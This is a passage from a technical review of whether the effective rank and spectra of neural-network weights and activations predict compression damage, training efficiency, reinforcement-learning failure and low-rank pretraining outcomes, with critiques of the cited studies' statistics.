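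This could also affect how researchers interpret a falling effective rank. Weilun Xu cites theory for simplified models in which the part of the output weights that rules out implausible tokens keeps growing during training, while the part that chooses between plausible ones stays finite. If the first part lies along the largest singular directions and the second along the smallest, the effective rank would fall without the model losing any of its ability to choose between plausible tokens. Results from the ten models support the claim about the smallest directions, but the one about the largest has not been established.

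### Are singular vectors interpretable?

A matrix's singular vectors need not match the features a network uses, because singular vectors must be perpendicular and features don't have to be. Suppose a matrix detects two features whose input directions are 60 degrees apart and maps them to two separate outputs, each with a strength of 1. Its singular values are 1.22 and 0.71. The first singular direction is the sum of the two feature directions and the second is their difference, so neither corresponds to a single feature. If two singular values are equal, their directions aren't even unique, because any rotation of the pair works just as well.

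Some singular vectors do seem to be useful. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) summarizes 2025 work that split attention and MLP components into singular directions and found meaningful circuit behavior in low-rank subspaces. This shows that a small group of singular directions can contain a circuit, but not that each direction has its own meaning.

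Modular arithmetic is a harder test because researchers already know the trigonometric method the network uses. In the comments on *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, a forum post about a digit classifier, one researcher described decomposing 400 checkpoints of Nanda's grokking model. Only five singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The first component seemed to represent memorization, since subtracting it from the model improved generalization. The other four were hard to interpret, and the researcher concluded that singular value decomposition is a poor way to find interpretable components. This evidence is informal and concerns weights over time rather than a single weight matrix, but it suggests that even a correct count of the important directions may not identify what the network has learned.

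## What effective rank has been shown to predict

A measure that predicts something researchers want to know can be useful even if nobody can interpret the singular directions behind it. The loss, model size and training settings are already known and predict a great deal, so the spectrum has to improve on them. Researchers have tested how well it predicts four outcomes, some much more carefully than others: how well a model survives compression, how many tokens it needs for training, whether a reinforcement-learning agent keeps improving, and how well a model performs after training under a rank restriction.

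### Damage from compressing a model

Truncation can make a trained model smaller. An m by n matrix contains mn numbers, while the two factors of its rank-k truncation contain k(m + n). For a square matrix, truncation saves memory only if k is less than half the dimension.

Mingxue Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tested whether the spectrum of a language model's weights predicts how much accuracy the model will lose when compressed. Xu compressed Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion, using four methods. Plain truncation uses only the weights. ASVD first scales each input channel by its typical activation, and keeps more directions in the layers whose compression hurts the model most. A variant of ASVD uses the stable rank to decide how many directions to keep in each layer. SVD-LLM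 truncates and then adjusts the factors to reproduce the layer's outputs on sample text.

The main result is that the product γρ predicts accuracy after compression with ASVD, where γ is the fraction of parameters kept and ρ is the mean stable rank of the matrices. Predictions from fits that left out the case being predicted had a correlation with the true values of 0.890 for attention layers and 0.839 for MLP layers. The best formulas for the other compression methods did worse.

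| Compression method | Attention layers | MLP layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truncation | 0.465 | 0.298 | 0.718 |
| ASVD | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.823 |
| ASVD, guided by stable rank | 0.560 | 0.542 | 0.227 |
| SVD-LLM | 0.536 | 0.756 | 0.286 |

Chance could explain some of these values. Mingxue Xu tried 42 prepared formulas and 20 from an automatic search, with only 16 cases for most entries in the table. If 62 independent formulas were unrelated to accuracy, the best would typically still reach a correlation of about 0.6 on the 16 cases used to fit it. Leaving cases out of the fit and overlap between the formulas both lower this figure, but it is high enough to cast doubt on the weaker results. For perplexity, the exponential of the loss, the best overall correlation was only 0.093.

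The formula also doesn't match its explanation. Mingxue Xu describes γ as the aggressiveness of the compression, but γ is the fraction of parameters that remain. Keeping more parameters should reduce the damage, while a higher stable rank should increase it, so their product combines opposite effects. A model that keeps 90% of its parameters and has a stable rank of 10 gets the same product, 9, as one that keeps 30% and has a stable rank of 30, although the damage should be far greater in the second. The formula can still fit well if most of the variation in the product comes from one of the two factors.

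The theoretical argument relies on the bound that truncating a matrix to k directions loses at least a fraction 1 − k/ρ of its squared Frobenius norm, where ρ is the stable rank. The bound is correct, but it is negative, and so useless, when k exceeds ρ. For a square random matrix, ρ is a quarter of the dimension, which is also the value of k when γ is 0.5. Trained matrices with a few dominant directions have a lower stable rank, so the bound is useless for even more values of k.

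For plain truncation, the best formula on five of the six accuracy tests used only the stable rank and the original number of parameters. Such a formula makes the same prediction for mild and severe compression of one model, so its success must come from predicting differences between models. Mingxue Xu acknowledges that the work lacks a comparison with a straight line in γ, confidence intervals, and a test of whether formulas fitted to one model family work on the other. Without that comparison, there is no good evidence that the spectrum improves predictions made from model size and the amount of compression.

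### Lowering the rank on purpose

Changing the spectrum during training gives stronger evidence. Instead of scaling all the singular values equally, as ordinary weight decay does, the method that Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov propose in *Spectral Weight Decay* subtracts the same amount from each:

W = Z − ηλUVᵀ

where Z is the matrix after the optimizer's step, U and V contain its output and input directions, and η and λ are again the learning rate and decay strength. If the singular values are 10 and 1, subtracting 0.5 leaves 9.5 and 0.5, so the larger goes from 10 times the smaller to 19 times.

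In a 257-million-parameter model trained on web text with Adam, a decay strength of 0.7 cut the mean effective rank of the weight matrices 2.17-fold compared with no decay and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. Andriianov and colleagues prefer effective rank to stable rank because truncating each matrix to its effective rank, rounded up, preserved the model's quality, while truncating further quickly made it worse. Stable rank misses this threshold because a single dominant singular value can keep it near 1 while the model uses many other directions. In the ten-value matrix used earlier to compare the measures, truncating to the effective rank of 5.66 would keep six directions, while truncating to the stable rank of 1.09 would keep two.

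The threshold was tested on a model trained with strong spectral decay, so the rule may not carry over to ordinary models. Truncating a random square matrix to its effective rank, which is 81% of its dimension, would increase the number of stored values by 62%.

When validation loss was allowed to rise by 4%, the method permitted 1.89-fold compression of a 500-million-parameter model, compared with 1.14-fold after standard weight decay. The compressed models ran 1.18 and 1.01 times as fast as the uncompressed one, respectively. The 4% limit is fairly generous, because at a loss of about 3, a rise of that size increases perplexity by 13%.

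In this case the spectrum does add information beyond model size and loss, since models of the same size and similar loss differed in how far they could shrink. This is not very surprising, because truncation works by discarding small singular values. But effective rank doesn't fully determine how much compression raises the loss. In a 124-million-parameter model, plain truncation to 1.43-fold compression raised the loss by 0.036, while SVD-LLM raised it by 0.020 at almost the same compression because it also accounts for the layer's inputs.

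The timing of spectral decay also mattered. When Andriianov and colleagues applied it for 1,000 steps to an already trained 124-million-parameter model, effective rank fell by only 15.9% and loss rose by 2.46%. With Muon, even decay throughout training lowered the rank only with a large increase in loss.

To test whether the method limits memorization, they also trained an MLP on 3,000 handwritten digits after replacing 60% of the labels at random, then measured its accuracy on digits with correct labels. It reached 63.6% with spectral decay, 45.8% with ordinary decay and 45.7% with neither. Ordinary decay didn't help, which suggests that smaller weights alone don't explain the gain. At 10% noise, the results with spectral decay matched those with no decay exactly, in both mean and spread, so tuning had probably switched spectral decay off. Restricting the spectrum therefore seems to help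 when many labels are wrong. This is compatible with the finding that rank caps didn't speed up grokking, where all the training labels were correct.

### Tokens needed to reach a given loss

In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) used activation spectra to forecast training efficiency. They trained 12-layer language models with successive versions of the modded-NanoGPT code, each adding a change to the previous one. For each version, they compared six batch sizes and counted the tokens needed to reach a validation loss of 3.2. They tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size so that the effect of a poor learning rate would not be mistaken for an effect of batch size.

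Runs with the same final loss but different batch sizes had clearly different activation spectra. The differences were smaller with Adam than with Muon but were still present. In one configuration, changing the random seed altered the spectrum far less than changing the batch size did. Two models with equal loss can therefore represent text in measurably different ways, although these differences may not affect what the models can do.

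Liu and colleagues based the forecast on a decay exponent, not effective rank. They took the covariance of the last layer's activations early in training and fitted the exponent to only the 100th to 200th largest eigenvalues. If the jth largest eigenvalue of a 768-dimensional layer were proportional to 1/j, those eigenvalues would account for about 10% of the variance. Effective rank also depends on the other 90%, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

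Within each version of the code, the batch sizes with a smaller early exponent usually needed fewer tokens, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97. With six batch sizes, a perfect ordering scores 1 and an ordering with one pair of neighbours swapped scores 0.943, so the mean would be 0.97 if half of the versions had one such swap and the rest had none. When Liu and colleagues rescaled the exponents and pooled the versions, the correlation was 0.93. In models with 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters, the mean was 0.95, but these comparisons had at most four batch sizes, and a random ordering of four has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect.

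A smaller exponent means a flatter tail, so the more efficient runs had more diffuse activations within the window. This is the opposite of what we would expect if compression marked progress. Liu and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which each eigenvalue reflects how well the network has learned one feature. If two runs have learned a stronger feature equally well, the one with the flatter tail has learned more of the weaker features and will finish sooner.

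The forecast by Liu and colleagues depends on when in training they measured, in which layer, and in which part of the spectrum. The correlation was generally strongest about a fifth of the way through training. In three versions it began strongly negative, and in three others it later decayed to about 0.5. Windows nearer the top of the spectrum gave less consistent results. In the 36-layer models, early and middle layers had weak correlations or ones that changed sign, and the last layer had the strongest positive correlation in all three families tested. Liu and colleagues also moved the window for deeper models, to positions 200 to 400 with 36 layers and 400 to 800 with 48. Anyone applying the method to a new architecture would have to make these choices before knowing the outcome.

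It's less clear whether the exponent predicts better than information that is easier to obtain. Batch size alone does not predict the order, because in at least one family the most efficient batch was neither the smallest nor the largest. Validation loss at the same early point might be a better predictor than batch size. Liu and colleagues used it to choose learning rates, but their main analysis does not compare its forecasts with the exponent's. A run that will finish sooner may already have a lower loss, in which case the loss would give the same forecast with less computation than the spectrum.

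### Failing agents in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning agents learn from rewards, and many include a network, called a Q-network or critic, that estimates the total future reward from each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next step, which is called bootstrapping. The targets therefore keep changing, and some networks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things.

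Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, linked such failures to a loss of effective rank in the activations of a Q-network's last hidden layer during training. This loss was strongly associated with poor performance, though they did not claim that rank loss was the only problem with Q-learning. In Atari games, the rank still collapsed when the agent learned from a recorded dataset four times as large. They defined effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that make up 99% of the sum, which gives 10 for the ten-value matrix instead of 5.66.

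A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022), found that the association depended on the settings. It covered agents trained on recorded data from three collections of tasks. With one algorithm, small batches and a narrow range of learning rates, Atari agents with a higher rank performed better. When the study added other models and a much wider range of settings, including different activation functions, dataset sizes and extra training objectives, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed.

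Some changes, such as adding an objective that pushes representations apart, could raise the rank without necessarily improving performance. Agents trained to imitate the recorded actions had a higher rank than Q-learning agents but coped less well with random disturbances. The rank first fell to a minimum while the agents learned simple behaviours, then rose as they learned complex ones, and sometimes fell again as performance got worse. A low rank could therefore occur early in a successful run or late in a failing one. Gulcehre and colleagues still found a strong link between rank and performance in a restricted case, ReLU Q-networks trained for many steps on a fixed dataset.

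Researchers have continued to treat falling rank as a warning sign. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that when an agent's performance collapsed while it was learning several Atari games at once, the effective rank of its activations also fell. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causal mechanisms for the loss of plasticity and a remedy that improved learning. The association in the first paper and the successful remedy in the second are not enough to show that low rank itself causes the harm.

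*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguished loss of rank from another common problem, value estimates that grow without limit. The study included 612 training runs on simulated robots, using unusually wide critics without normalization and several gradient updates for each step of experience. A safeguard stopped any run whose critic loss or value estimates exploded.

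On a running task called HalfCheetah, with 16 updates per step, the critics' effective rank collapsed and more than three quarters of their units became dormant, or almost inactive. But the agents' rewards kept rising, and the safeguard never stopped a run. Part of the collapse was only a drop from the untrained critic's rank, which reflects its random initial weights. The collapse may still have been harmful, since periodically resetting the critic led to higher rewards in all six paired comparisons, although a reset changes much more than rank.

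On two other tasks, Walker2d and Ant with four updates per step, some runs diverged and others did not, though they differed only in random seed. Bu and colleagues measured several signals at step 15,000 and scored how well each one separated the runs that would diverge by step 80,000 from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Signal at step 15,000 | Walker2d (31 of 64 diverged) | Ant (11 of 32 diverged) |
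|---|---|---|
| Growth of the value estimates | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in effective rank from its peak after learning began | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.381 | 0.372 |

All the runs on a task had the same hyperparameters, so the fall in rank added information beyond them, but it did not clearly add any beyond the value estimates, which the training program computes anyway. The gap between the first two scores on Walker2d is much smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for value growth runs from 0.655 to 0.885. Rank also gave no earlier warning than the value estimates. Bu and colleagues recorded 24 runs more closely, and rank departed from its baseline in only 14 of them, typically 500 steps after the value estimates did.

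Even plasticity is an unreliable guide to performance. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that on a simulated four-legged running task, most runs that never did better than random behaviour had lost their plasticity catastrophically. But it also found agents that often failed under heavy noise with only mild plasticity loss, and a case in which plasticity and final performance were weakly negatively correlated. A fall in rank can therefore be a reasonable warning within a fixed set-up, but differences in rank between agents with different settings are hard to interpret.

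### Pretraining with a rank restriction

Low-rank pretraining saves memory by restricting part of training to a limited number of directions. Shivagunde and colleagues compared five such methods with full-rank training in models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters. GaLore and Fira restrict the optimizer, CoLA and SLTrain change the form of the weight matrices, and ReLoRA repeatedly merges low-rank updates into the weights.

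Methods that reached similar perplexity produced different networks. At 350 million parameters, CoLA reached a perplexity of 19.6 and full-rank training 19.4, but CoLA's weights had lower effective and stable ranks. GaLore, at 19.9, matched the full-rank spectrum much more closely. But when Shivagunde and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights from different methods, the loss rose by roughly 2 to 8 at the worst point, even between GaLore and full-rank training. They left CoLA out of this test because its factors have a nonlinear function between them.

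They also report that perplexity did not predict how the methods ranked on other tasks. Fira had the lowest perplexity at every size, but CoLA led in several test categories at the two larger sizes. At 350 million parameters, CoLA averaged 43.4 over the 11 tests and Fira averaged 42.8. This lead comes entirely from one reading-comprehension test, on which CoLA scored 55.5 and Fira 47.0. Over the other ten, Fira led by 42.4 to 42.2. Each method was trained only once at each size, so neither gap is good evidence of a difference that would hold up in repeated runs.

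To see whether adding other measurements could predict test scores better than the loss, Shivagunde and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the average scores of 90 checkpoints, five from each run. They added eight features that describe spectra, activations and the shape of the loss surface. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores when the fit left out one model size or one training method.

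| Information used | One size left out | One method left out |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.873 | 0.864 |
| Eight other features | 0.498 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.913 | 0.895 |

The improvement is modest and probably overstated. Shivagunde and colleagues chose the eight features because each feature's correlation with the test scores had the same sign at all three sizes. The scores they later held out had therefore already influenced that choice.

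Five of the eight features describe the spectra of weights or of weight changes between checkpoints, and these had the weakest correlations with the test scores. Their median strength was between 0.17 and 0.35, compared with 0.62 to 0.69 for the other three. The eight features include the effective rank of the weight changes but not that of the weights themselves. The effective rank of the changes correlated positively with the scores at all three sizes (0.30, 0.70 and 0.18), so more diffuse updates went with better scores.

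The three strongest features may help the regression partly by indicating how long a model has trained. One is the height of the loss barrier between consecutive checkpoints, which shrinks during training. The other two compare a model's activations with those of the full-rank model, and the activations become less similar over time. Later checkpoints also tend to score higher, so a feature that tracks training time could help predict the score. Shivagunde and colleagues did not report a regression that added only the rank measures to the loss, so their results do not show that rank itself improves the prediction. Adding the training step first and then the rank measures would test this directly.
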